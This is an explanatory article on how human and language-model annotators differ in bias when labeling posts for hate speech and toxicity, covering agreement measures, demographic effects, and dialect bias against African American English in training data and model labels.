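# How human and language-model annotators differ in bias when labeling content for moderation

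## What is a moderation label, and when is it biased?

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform keeps, hides or removes. It relies on labels, which are the categories or scores that annotators give posts, such as "hateful", "not hateful", "offensive but not hate speech", or a toxicity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An annotator, also called a labeler or rater, may be a person working through a queue of posts or a language model given the same posts and the same question. Annotators often disagree, and annotation bias is the systematic part of their disagreement, which depends on who or what does the labeling. This bias is not necessarily error, and much of the subject's difficulty is in telling when it is.

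### One post and its three uses

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built a dataset of about 25,000 tweets, all containing words from a crowd-sourced list of hate terms. One tweet, from when Washington's American football team still had a slur for Native Americans as its name, reads "Why no boycott of racist 'redskins'? #Redskins #ChangeTheName". Paid crowdworkers put each tweet into one of three categories: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers gave them a short definition of hate speech (roughly, language that expresses hatred toward a group or is intended to demean its members) and a paragraph of explanation. They told the workers to think about context, and that no single word, however offensive, is enough to decide the category. At least three workers labeled each tweet,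 and the majority decision became its label.

Most of the workers labeled the boycott tweet hate speech. The tweet contains a slur, but its writer was attacking the slur. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed the tweet and reacted to the word, but a worker might also have reasoned that printing the slur demeans people no matter who does it. Either way, the tweet now had one label, which could serve three purposes.

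The first is training a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new posts. Davidson and colleagues trained one that rated the boycott tweet as merely offensive. That rating is arguably closer to the truth, but it counted as a mistake because the workers' label was the standard. By that standard, the classifier caught 61% of the hate speech, and only 44% of the tweets it flagged as hate speech were hate speech. Some of this shortfall is due to errors in the labels, but how much is unknown.

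Researchers also use labels to measure how much hate speech there is. In this dataset, 5% of tweets were hate speech by majority vote and 1.3% by unanimous vote, so the voting rule alone changes the answer almost fourfold. Researchers often measure indirectly, with a classifier trained on people's labels. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages from the social network Parler, used such a classifier to score toxicity. The classifier gave "Catch them and throw them all in prison" about 0.51 and "Time to boycott Amazon" about 0.10. To identify hate speech, the study used a dictionary and counted any message with at least one listed term. A dictionary that listed the team's name would always count the boycott tweet as hate speech.

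Finally, platforms use labels to remove posts, a job Meta is increasingly giving to AI models. A wrong label here harms the person who wrote the post, for example when a platform removes a protest against a slur under its rule against slurs.

### Hate speech, offensiveness and toxicity

These three words name different things, and annotators who mix them up will disagree without differing in any belief about the post.

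Hate speech depends on the target, the person or group a post attacks. The United Nations definition, which *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) quotes, covers communication that attacks or demeans people "on the basis of who they are". Offensive language needs no such target; profanity or a plain insult is enough. Someone quoting rap lyrics, for example, can be coarse without attacking a group. Hate speech can also contain no slurs, as in a tweet from the 2017 dataset which said that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive in the United States.

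Toxicity usually refers to a comment's effect on a conversation. Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring comments, counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably make people leave the conversation. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this", which might be toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech, because it has nothing to do with a protected identity.

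Researchers use these terms more loosely in practice. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) defines toxic speech as vulgar or profane text, which is closer to what others call offensive. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 23 reported no definition and 41 had their own.

The wording of a definition affects models too. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez gave language models definitions borrowed from other datasets. The models flagged too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, when the definitions were narrow and required an attack on identity, and too many, by 9 to 13 points, when the definitions were broad.

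### How a language model comes to label posts

A language model learns what counts as "hateful" in stages. During pretraining, developers train it to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. The collection includes insults, arguments about insults and websites' moderation policies. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In alignment training (or post-training), developers then train the model further on instructions with suitable answers, people's preferences between competing answers, and safety rules. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use.

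To get a label, a user writes a prompt. Masud and colleagues used a basic prompt consisting of the post followed by "Is the given statement hateful?" and a request for a one-word answer. Users can add a definition or a few labeled examples. They can also tell the model to answer as a person of a stated age, race or religion, which is called persona prompting. Casanova and colleagues argue that the model already has a concept of toxicity from its training, which competes with the user's definition.

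### Measuring agreement

The usual first check on labels, whether from people or models, is how often two annotators give the same one. Raw percentages flatter them, because two raters who flagged posts at random would still agree on many. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters each flag 30 of 100 posts and give the same label to 80 of the 100. By chance, both would flag a post with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would pass it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so $p_e$ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

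If each rater instead flags only 10 posts and agreement stays at 80, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about −0.11. The raters must then never have flagged the same post, so they agreed only on posts that neither flagged. This is a practical concern because hate is rare in most collections. The crowdsourcing company reported 92% agreement for the 2017 tweets, but raters were unanimous on only about a quarter of the tweets that a majority called hate speech.

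Kappa has no settled threshold for a good value, and a high kappa does not mean the labels are right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, stress that annotators can agree while misreading a concept in the same way. If all the workers who saw the boycott tweet skimmed it and stopped at the slur, they would agree perfectly, and adding a hundred more who did the same would not correct the label. Shared error is the part of annotators' error that they have in common, so it does not average out as labels accumulate.

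### Two meanings of bias

In one sense, an annotator is biased when their labels consistently err in one direction, judged against a standard such as a written policy or expert labels. For example, a worker is biased in this sense if they flag every tweet containing a slur under a guideline that words alone do not determine the label.

In the other sense, bias is a systematic difference between groups of annotators where no standard exists. Masud and colleagues work with a dataset in which people from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore labeled the same English posts as hateful or not, sometimes with different results. If Singaporeans flag a post that Australians pass, and no rule covers it, the difference is measurable but neither group is wrong. The same applies to severity, a rater's threshold for calling content hateful. A rater with low severity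 flags more content, but nobody can say whether that is too much until someone decides where the threshold should be.

Treating the majority label as the standard makes it easy to shift from the second sense of bias to the first. At least 48 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed settle disagreements by simple majority, which assumes that a true label exists and that consensus reveals it. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out that an annotator far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but not necessarily prejudiced. A member of the affected community may know more about the post than everyone else, in which case the prejudice is in the average. A worker who marked the boycott tweet as harmless because they knew of the campaign to rename the team would have been the outlier.

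Nor does a dissenting label reveal its own cause. Harvey and colleagues separate several, and most of them could apply to the boycott tweet:

- A worker may have ignored the instructions (error).
- The instructions may not cover slurs that appear in a protest (ambiguity).
- The tweet may be too short to show what its writer meant (impossibility).
- Workers may hold different values about printing slurs at all (subjectivity).

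More training helps with the first cause but not the third. Harvey and colleagues add a fifth cause, identity, where a label is unsuitable because of who produced it. Their example is a model's answer in a task meant to collect human preferences.

### Recording opinions or applying a rule

The people who commission labels can partly choose whether a standard exists. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation records what annotators themselves think, which is what a researcher studying public attitudes needs. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one rule, set out in a guideline, whether or not they agree with it. A platform needs this kind of labeling to enforce its content policy.

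Suppose 8 of 20 annotators call the boycott tweet hateful. Under the descriptive approach, this split is a finding about how these people see the tweet, and a majority vote would discard it. Under the prescriptive approach, the split means that either some annotators misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and someone has to find out which and fix it.

To show how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

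| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed written criteria, setting personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Workers given a short definition agreed with each other no more than workers asked for their own opinion, which suggests that those given the definition still relied on their own opinions. The agreement scores would probably be higher on ordinary posts, because the researchers used only tweets from the 2017 dataset on which the original workers had split two to one. The score of 0.78 shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but the rule could still be a bad one.

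This is a problem for many existing datasets. Röttger and colleagues judge that the 2017 dataset fits neither approach clearly, because its guideline set a rule but was brief and left much to the worker's judgment. A two-to-one vote in that dataset could reflect a difference of opinion or a mistake, and the label alone does not show which.

### The hypothesis

Human and model biases might have different sources. People's labels may vary with their background and group membership, including whether a post attacks their in-group (a group they belong to) or an out-group (one they do not), while a model's labels may reflect its training data and alignment training. If so, human labels should change when the pool of annotators changes, and a model's labels should change when developers train it differently.

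*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, reports that annotators' gender, race, age and politics influence their labels, but warns against predicting an individual's labels from their group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) suggests regarding a model as an aggregate of its training data, in which case the model may underrepresent minority views much as a majority vote does. A model's bias could then come from the people who wrote its training text and supplied the preferences.

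Models also influence human labels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels proposed by a model. The checkers tend to confirm plausible suggestions, so a label attributed to a person may be partly the model's.

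## How do background and group membership shape the labels people give?

Two people can label the same post differently under the same instructions. One may belong to the group under attack, or understand an insult that the other misses. They may hold different beliefs about race and free speech, or different stereotypes about the target. Long exposure to abuse may also change what a person flags. These influences overlap, and most research on them measures associations, so it can show that a group labels differently without proving why.

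### Identification with the target

In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested whether people react more strongly to attacks on their own group. They used 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, rated by 10,000 annotators. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as how disrespectful, insulting or violent it was, and marked which groups it targeted. They also reported their own race, gender, politics and other attributes.

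Raw averages would mislead here, because most comments had only a few raters and some raters happened to get worse comments than others. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that can separate the quality of an exam essay from the strictness of its examiner. Their basic model is:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = h - (d + s + t_k)$$

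The left side is the log odds that a rater picks answer $k$ to a question about a comment over the next milder answer. On the right, $h$ is how hateful the comment is and $d$ is how extreme the question is (a comment must be more hateful to be called genocidal than to be called rude). The rater's severity, or threshold, is $s$, and $t_k$ reflects how rare the answer is.

Sachdeva and colleagues estimated how severely each of 4,276 Black and white annotators judged comments, once for comments attacking Black people and once for comments attacking white people. For equally hateful comments, the median Black annotator's odds of giving a harsher answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. An odds ratio of 1.42 raises a 50% chance to 59%, a moderate effect.

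In a further analysis of eight racial categories, White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators all rated attacks on their own group significantly more harshly than the model otherwise predicted. Latino annotators did not, although the data included many of them. Most individual annotators showed no statistically detectable lean in either direction, but each had rated only about six relevant comments, so the test could easily have missed a lean.

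Two comments, each rated by more than 50 people, illustrate the differences. One was a crude insult to a Black woman. Black annotators found it more disrespectful, humiliating and hateful than white annotators did, but the two groups agreed on how violent it was. The other argued that women don't need to be funny because men will sleep with them anyway. Women found it more insulting than men did, but both groups mostly agreed that it was not hate speech, so a dataset with only a yes-or-no hate speech label would have missed the difference.

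### Knowledge of a group's language

Members of a group may also know things that outsiders don't. African American English (AAE), a family of dialects common among Black Americans, has words and grammar that other readers can mistake for rudeness. Groups sometimes reclaim a slur and use it in a friendly way among themselves. Sachdeva and colleagues note that outsiders may read this as hate, especially since annotators rarely know who wrote a comment.

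Outsiders can also miss an insult. The post "I don't get government benefits just for being white" contains no slur or swearword. To see it as racist, a reader has to recognize the implied claim that Black people get benefits for being Black.

That post comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which reports two studies of American annotators. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless and written in AAE, and five contained swearwords but attacked nobody. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six raters per post.

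The researchers expected white annotators to find the AAE posts more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. The test was weak because it used only five posts and about 80 Black participants, and not every Black American uses the dialect. The second study did find that conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap in racism ratings was especially large for posts containing a reclaimed form of the N-word. Attitudes toward a dialect may therefore affect ratings as much as familiarity with it does.

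### Political and moral beliefs

Sap and colleagues also surveyed participants about their beliefs. The table shows how these beliefs correlated with racism ratings of the five anti-Black posts in the first study. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people who scored higher on the trait tended to rate the posts as less racist.

| Annotator's trait | Correlation with racism ratings |
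|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech causes harm | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 |

Annotators' racist beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Race accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, partly because only 13% of participants were Black, while racist beliefs accounted for about 26%.

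The strongest correlation is partly to be expected, because the questionnaire measured racist beliefs partly by whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with that post are unlikely to call it racist. Participants also answered the questionnaire after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their ratings. The second study, which used a wider range of posts and a shorter questionnaire, found weaker associations in the same direction.

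Conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but rated posts with swearwords as more offensive. People with traditional values also objected more to swearing. A single severity score for each annotator would average over these opposite tendencies and hide the effect of a dataset's contents. The same conservative annotator could look lenient on a dataset full of racist claims and strict on one full of profanity.

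### Stereotypes about the target

Annotators' views of a group can affect how they label posts about it, even when they don't belong to the group. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked American adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. The researchers scored warmth from ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and competence from a rating of intelligence. The participants then read a short definition of hate speech and labeled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. Earlier annotators had disagreed on every post. The main analysis used the 857 participants who passed checks on their understanding of the definition.

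People labeled more posts as hateful when the posts were about groups they considered competent. Each extra point of perceived competence, on a scale from 1 to 8, went with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more across the whole scale. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that annotators overlook attacks on groups they have a low opinion of.

Davani and colleagues found the opposite pattern among trained annotators, whose majority label was more often "hate" when a post mentioned a group stereotyped as incompetent. The study examined 27,665 Gab posts labeled by 18 research assistants, who had studied a coding manual and passed a test. The researchers had no questionnaires this time, so they estimated each group's stereotype from how closely its name was associated, in English text, with words for warmth and competence.

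The comparison between the two studies cannot show that training reversed the annotators' lean. Training may have taught the assistants to look for attacks on marginalized groups, but the assistants were also mostly young, educated and liberal. The first study also used the same number of posts for each group, while the second used whatever the collection contained, and people on Gab may attack marginalized groups more often.

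Both teams found signs of these patterns in automated tools. Classifiers that Davani and colleagues trained on the Gab labels raised more false alarms on posts mentioning groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts correlated somewhat better with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other annotators (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

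### Habituation to abuse

People who read abuse every day may stop reacting to it and flag less over time, even if their values and the posts stay the same. Exposure could also lead them to flag more, by teaching them to notice threats they used to miss.

Annotation studies offer little direct evidence about the effect of exposure to abuse. A good test would have the same people relabel the same posts after weeks of work, or would record how much abuse each annotator had already seen. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the Gab assistants labeled 5,109 posts each on average, so they had plenty of exposure. But they also differed from the untrained participants in training, age and politics, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of exposure.

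The results on identification give some reason to doubt that habituation is the main influence. Black Americans presumably encounter more anti-Black abuse than white Americans do, so if familiarity mostly dulled people's reactions, Black annotators should flag it less. Sachdeva and colleagues found that they flag it more.

### How much do demographics explain?

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, report that demographics account for about 8% of the variation in labels and that the text matters far more. They analyzed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six annotators had judged as sexist or not. Their statistical model estimated the effects of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and allowed each tweet and each annotator a separate tendency toward "yes" or "no".

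The 8% is what remains after the model accounts for differences between tweets, individual annotators and languages. The paper's summary attributes it to demographics, but its results section attributes it to demographics and residual error together.

The published numbers suggest that none of it is a demographic effect. Models of this type, which predict yes-or-no answers, conventionally assume a fixed residual variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. Adding this to the variances in the paper gives the following shares:

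| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual annotators | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The residual alone reproduces the reported 8%. The calculation leaves out the variation due to demographics, so the study does not show what share of the variation demographics explain. It does show that differences between tweets far outweigh differences between annotators, and that annotators still vary considerably after the model accounts for their demographics (the 12.9% in the table).

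Some demographic effects were large. The odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.46 times as high for Latino annotators as for white annotators, 0.63 times as high for people with only a high school education as for those with a bachelor's degree, and 0.06 times as high for annotators living in Africa as for those in Europe. Gender and age had no significant effect.

The model estimated that Black annotators had 5.50 times the odds of white annotators, but the statistical evidence for this was weak, and the figure is misleading on its own because the model multiplies the effects of ethnicity and region. A Black annotator living in Africa would have about 0.31 times the odds of a white annotator in Europe, so some Black annotators appear more sensitive than white annotators in Europe and others less.

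People also differ in many ways that demographics don't capture. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that personality as well as age affected how people answered questions about hate speech. For example, extraversion and agreeableness affected ratings of whether a post made groundless accusations or stirred up fear of a group.

### From group averages to individuals

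Even a well-established group difference may be of little use in predicting how one person will label content. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from their group's average. If white annotators are more likely on average to call AAE toxic, it does not follow that a particular white annotator will do so.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help predict individual labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits from that person's past labels. A second version added a component for each demographic group, based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, the researchers built a third version with the same components but assigned annotators to the groups at random, because a larger model might improve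 for reasons unrelated to demographics.

Real groups did not significantly improve predictions over the basic model or random groups. For women, the basic model scored 62.23 out of 100 on a standard measure of prediction quality, compared with 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones.

Demographics could still be useful despite this result. The basic model already had about 20 labels from most annotators, and those labels may contain the same information that age or gender would add. A platform that knows nothing else about a new annotator could still start from group averages. The test also left out race and politics, and it used comments of all kinds, whereas Sachdeva and colleagues matched the annotator's group to the group the comment targeted. Orlikowski and colleagues expect demographics to help more when the posts are about the groups in question.

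### How small averages hide large differences

*When Does Demographic Information Help* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) identifies conditions in which demographic information does help. Cai and Zafarani divided the comments that Sachdeva and colleagues had studied into training and test sets in 1,400 different ways, and each time compared a classifier that saw only the text with one that also saw the annotator's demographics. Demographics helped most when annotators mostly agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. Agreement in training gives the classifier a clear pattern to learn, while disagreement in testing leaves differences between annotators that demographics can help explain.

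The results also depended on the answer options, which were originally "hateful", "unclear" and "not hateful". When the researchers dropped the "unclear" label, typical disagreement fell to less than a tenth of its former level, and the link between disagreement on the test comments and the value of demographics almost disappeared. Limiting annotators to "yes" or "no" can make their backgrounds look irrelevant because it removes the cases where they matter.

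Cai and Zafarani then built a classifier that uses demographics mainly when the text alone doesn't yield a confident prediction. They scored it by how well it ranked hateful or offensive comments above others, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the original comments, demographics raised the score of their best version only from 87.07 to 87.39. On POPQUORN, a smaller dataset whose creators chose contentious comments, the score rose from 71.55 to 75.71. Some of that larger gain may come from recognizing individuals, because the same 262 annotators appeared in both training and testing, and age, race and education together can nearly identify one of them. Within the datasets, demographics helped mostly on comments that divided annotators and could make predictions worse where everyone agreed.

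The sexism study shows the same pattern numerically. If a white annotator has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, the study estimates that an otherwise similar Latino annotator has a 32% chance. For a tweet that is more blatantly sexist by one standard deviation on the model's scale, both annotators have a chance above 99%, although the odds ratio between them is the same. The tweets differed so much that most were clear cases like this one, so group differences could have little effect on the overall total.

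The share of variation that annotators' characteristics explain also depends on how researchers calculate it. Sap and colleagues first averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, which left only the differences between people. Racist beliefs could then account for about a quarter of the variation. In the sexism study, most of the variation was between tweets, which annotators' characteristics can't explain. A small group of annotators can also differ sharply from everyone else without adding much to the total variation.

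The choice of annotators decides the outcome on borderline posts, where users are also most likely to dispute a removal, but not on obvious violations such as death threats. For a platform, the effect on borderline posts may therefore matter more than the average share.

### Is in-group sensitivity bias or expertise?

Sachdeva and colleagues use the term "sensitivity" instead of "annotator bias" because no true label exists for most of their comments, and they consider greater sensitivity desirable when it protects marginalized people. The argument for treating sensitivity as expertise is that people who have lived with a kind of abuse have learned to recognize it, including which phrases come before worse ones and which jokes carry an insult. A majority vote can override this knowledge, and the majority is not neutral. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black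 posts, so an average that includes them partly reflects those beliefs.

One argument for calling in-group sensitivity a bias is that it can make labels inconsistent. A platform that bans attacks based on race has to apply the same threshold to every target. If an annotator's threshold changes with the target's identity, two equally hateful comments can get different labels. White annotators were also more sensitive to attacks on white people, and few of those who defend in-group sensitivity as expertise would defend it in that case. Sachdeva and colleagues explicitly reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. That may be the right moral judgment, but it means that sensitivity alone does not make an annotator right, and that some other basis is needed for deciding which sensitivities are justified.

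Expertise and partiality should affect labels differently. Someone with expertise should catch more hidden insults and also clear more harmless posts, such as those with reclaimed slurs. Someone who is partial to their group would flag more of everything that seems to target it. An expert should also be able to explain what a post means, and outsiders who hear the explanation should often change their labels. If the outsiders understand it and still disagree, the dispute is about values or partiality.

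Existing results don't settle which explanation is right. Sachdeva and colleagues measured shifts in threshold, which both explanations predict. Black and white annotators differed over how humiliating a comment was but not over how violent it was, which suggests that Black annotators were not just answering every question more harshly. But the comment contained no threat, so there was little violence to disagree about. Sap and colleagues found that Black annotators did not rate harmless AAE posts as less offensive, which is some evidence against the expertise explanation, though it comes from only five posts.

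Whether group differences in labels count as bias depends partly on whether the annotation is descriptive or prescriptive. In descriptive annotation, researchers want to record, among other things, how the people a comment targets react to it, so it makes little sense to call that reaction bias. In prescriptive annotation, an in-group member's knowledge of what a post means is valuable evidence, but using a lower threshold for their own group departs from the rule.

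### Guidelines and recruitment

Detailed guidelines can narrow the differences between annotators, but a short definition did not in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Similarly, the untrained participants in the stereotype study had all read a short definition and passed checks on it, but their labels still varied with their opinions of the target.

Training does not guarantee agreement either. The assistants who labeled the Gab posts had a manual and a test, but their kappa was only 0.23. Kappa is lower when hate labels are rare. A version that adjusts for this was 0.67, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 84%, but the assistants still often disagreed about which posts were hateful.

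The choice of annotators can have a larger effect on labels than the differences between individuals suggest, because majority voting magnifies differences between groups. Suppose 80% of liberals and 30% of conservatives would flag a certain post. A majority vote among three randomly chosen liberals would flag it about 90% of the time, compared with about 22% for three randomly chosen conservatives, so voting widens the gap from 50 percentage points to about 68.

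Researchers can deliberately recruit a more varied pool of annotators. In their second study, Sap and colleagues had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rate every post. Where annotators live also matters. In the sexism dataset, 64% of the people who labeled Spanish tweets came from Spanish-speaking countries, but only 24% of those who labeled English tweets came from English-speaking ones. Many English labels may therefore come from people who know the language but not the slang or the local politics.

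A more uniform pool of annotators will usually agree more, but this agreement can hide a bias that they share. Sap and colleagues note that some hate speech datasets used detailed definitions and others recruited annotators for their liberal views, yet researchers found bias against African American English (AAE) in some of them. For posts in AAE, they suggest recruiting people who speak the dialect, or telling annotators in advance that its typical words are not inherently toxic.

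Sachdeva and colleagues warn against the remedy of having members of each minority label the attacks on their own group. This would make use of their sensitivity but also give them the most distressing work. The researchers would rather train majority-group annotators to notice what minority annotators notice. They also suggest using their statistical model to find individuals whose labels shift strongly with the target's identity, then reading those labels to find out why before intervening.

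## What biases does a model take from its training data?

A language model's labels can lean in consistent directions because of the text it learned from, even though the model has no race, party or religion of its own to defend. Each time the model predicts a word during pretraining, the training process adjusts the model to make the actual word more probable. If a word or a kind of grammar often appears near insults, the model comes to associate it with insults. That association can affect the model's answer when a user later asks whether a post is hateful.

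The training text may also include very little of a dialect or language, or include it mostly as mockery. It also contains many people's ideas of what "toxic" means, which may not match the guideline a platform later puts in the prompt.

### Words that appear near abuse

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reports that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Perspective was a classifier trained on crowdworkers' labels rather than a prompted language model, but both kinds of system can learn to treat a word as a sign of toxicity regardless of how the writer uses it.

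*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a similar problem in software that labels emotions. The study compared tweets dense in AAE features with tweets in general American English, using the judgments of African American annotators fluent in the dialect as its standard. Models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in the AAE tweets. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false positive rate of 25% on the general American English tweets and 60% on the AAE tweets. Labels from models and out-group annotators also correlated more strongly with the dialect's profanity than labels from in-group annotators did. The study measured anger rather than toxicity, but an annotator who mistakes friendly swearing for anger could easily mistake it for abuse.

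Words for groups of people may mislead models too. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) lists "Killing me to see gays treated like that" as an example of biased labeling by models. The writer sympathizes with gay people, but "killing" and "gays" also occur together in threats. The paper suggests that keywords influenced the models' labels, but bases this on a chart of the dataset's most common words, which is weak evidence.

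### How training text represents a dialect

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open collections of pretraining text for African American English (AAE), using a program that estimates a text's dialect from its vocabulary. The program classified 0.007% of the documents in one large collection, RedPajama, as AAE. The highest share in any collection was 0.18%.

Three native speakers of the dialect then checked a sample from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Even among texts that the program rated at least 90% likely to be AAE, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or names of musicians, so the true share of AAE may be even lower.

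The AAE in C4 was also unlike everyday speech. About 12% of the documents that the program identified overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The native speakers thought 51% of the texts with recognizable AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some were companies' marketing posts. The speakers judged about a quarter to reinforce stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones.

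Developers usually filter web text before training on it, which can make the coverage worse. C4's list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but, by Deas and colleagues' counts, about 37% of those classified as AAE. They also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English. A filter meant to remove abuse can therefore also remove ordinary conversations from which a model could have learned that a word is often harmless.

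### The same fault in human-labeled data

Datasets labeled by people showed dialect bias before language models took over any of the labeling. In 2019, Sap and colleagues examined the 2017 dataset with the boycott tweet and a 2018 set of about 100,000 tweets. In both, tweets whose vocabulary suggested African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labeled as, for example, "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.36).

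The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset's human labels and tested it on tweets held back from training. They compared each classifier's mistakes on AAE tweets with its mistakes on "White-aligned" tweets, whose vocabulary is typical of areas with many white residents.

| Classifier's mistake | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset: wrongly labeled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
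| 2017 dataset: wrongly labeled "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 dataset: wrongly labeled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 dataset: wrongly labeled "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers tended to flag tweets in African American English and pass tweets in White-aligned English. The pattern also appeared in new tweets by people who had reported their own race. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

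The workers' prejudices cannot fully explain the 46.3%, because the workers themselves had not labeled those tweets offensive. The 2017 dataset's reliance on a list of hate terms probably contributed. The workers labeled 77% of its tweets offensive, and AAE tweets without a listed term never entered it, so a classifier could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offense. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) makes the more general point that even with perfect labels, a classifier may learn a false link between AAE and abuse.

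### When a model supplies the labels

In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) tested what happens when language models replace the human annotators at the start of this process. They had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets and trained classifiers on the models' labels for each dataset. They then ran the classifiers on tweets in AAE and in Standard American English (SAE).

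Replacing human annotators with classifiers did not remove the bias against African American English (AAE). The classifiers put AAE tweets into negative categories, such as hate, offensive, abuse and racism, at a higher rate than Standard American English (SAE) tweets. Differences in subject matter could partly explain this, but they do not so easily explain the classifiers' higher false positive rate on AAE tweets.

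Classifiers trained on a model's labels may also pick up bias from the choice of tweets, as they could with human labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring the models' own labels. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in both SAE and AAE, keeping the content the same and changing features such as verb forms and the spelling of "-ing". He then asked 19 models from nine organizations whether each version was toxic.

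On average, the models called the AAE version toxic 9.1 percentage points more often than the SAE version, and 18 of the 19 models had a gap in that direction. At that rate, a model that called 10 of 100 SAE messages toxic would call about 19 of the AAE versions toxic. For anger, the average gap was 15.3 points, and all 19 models had a gap in the same direction.

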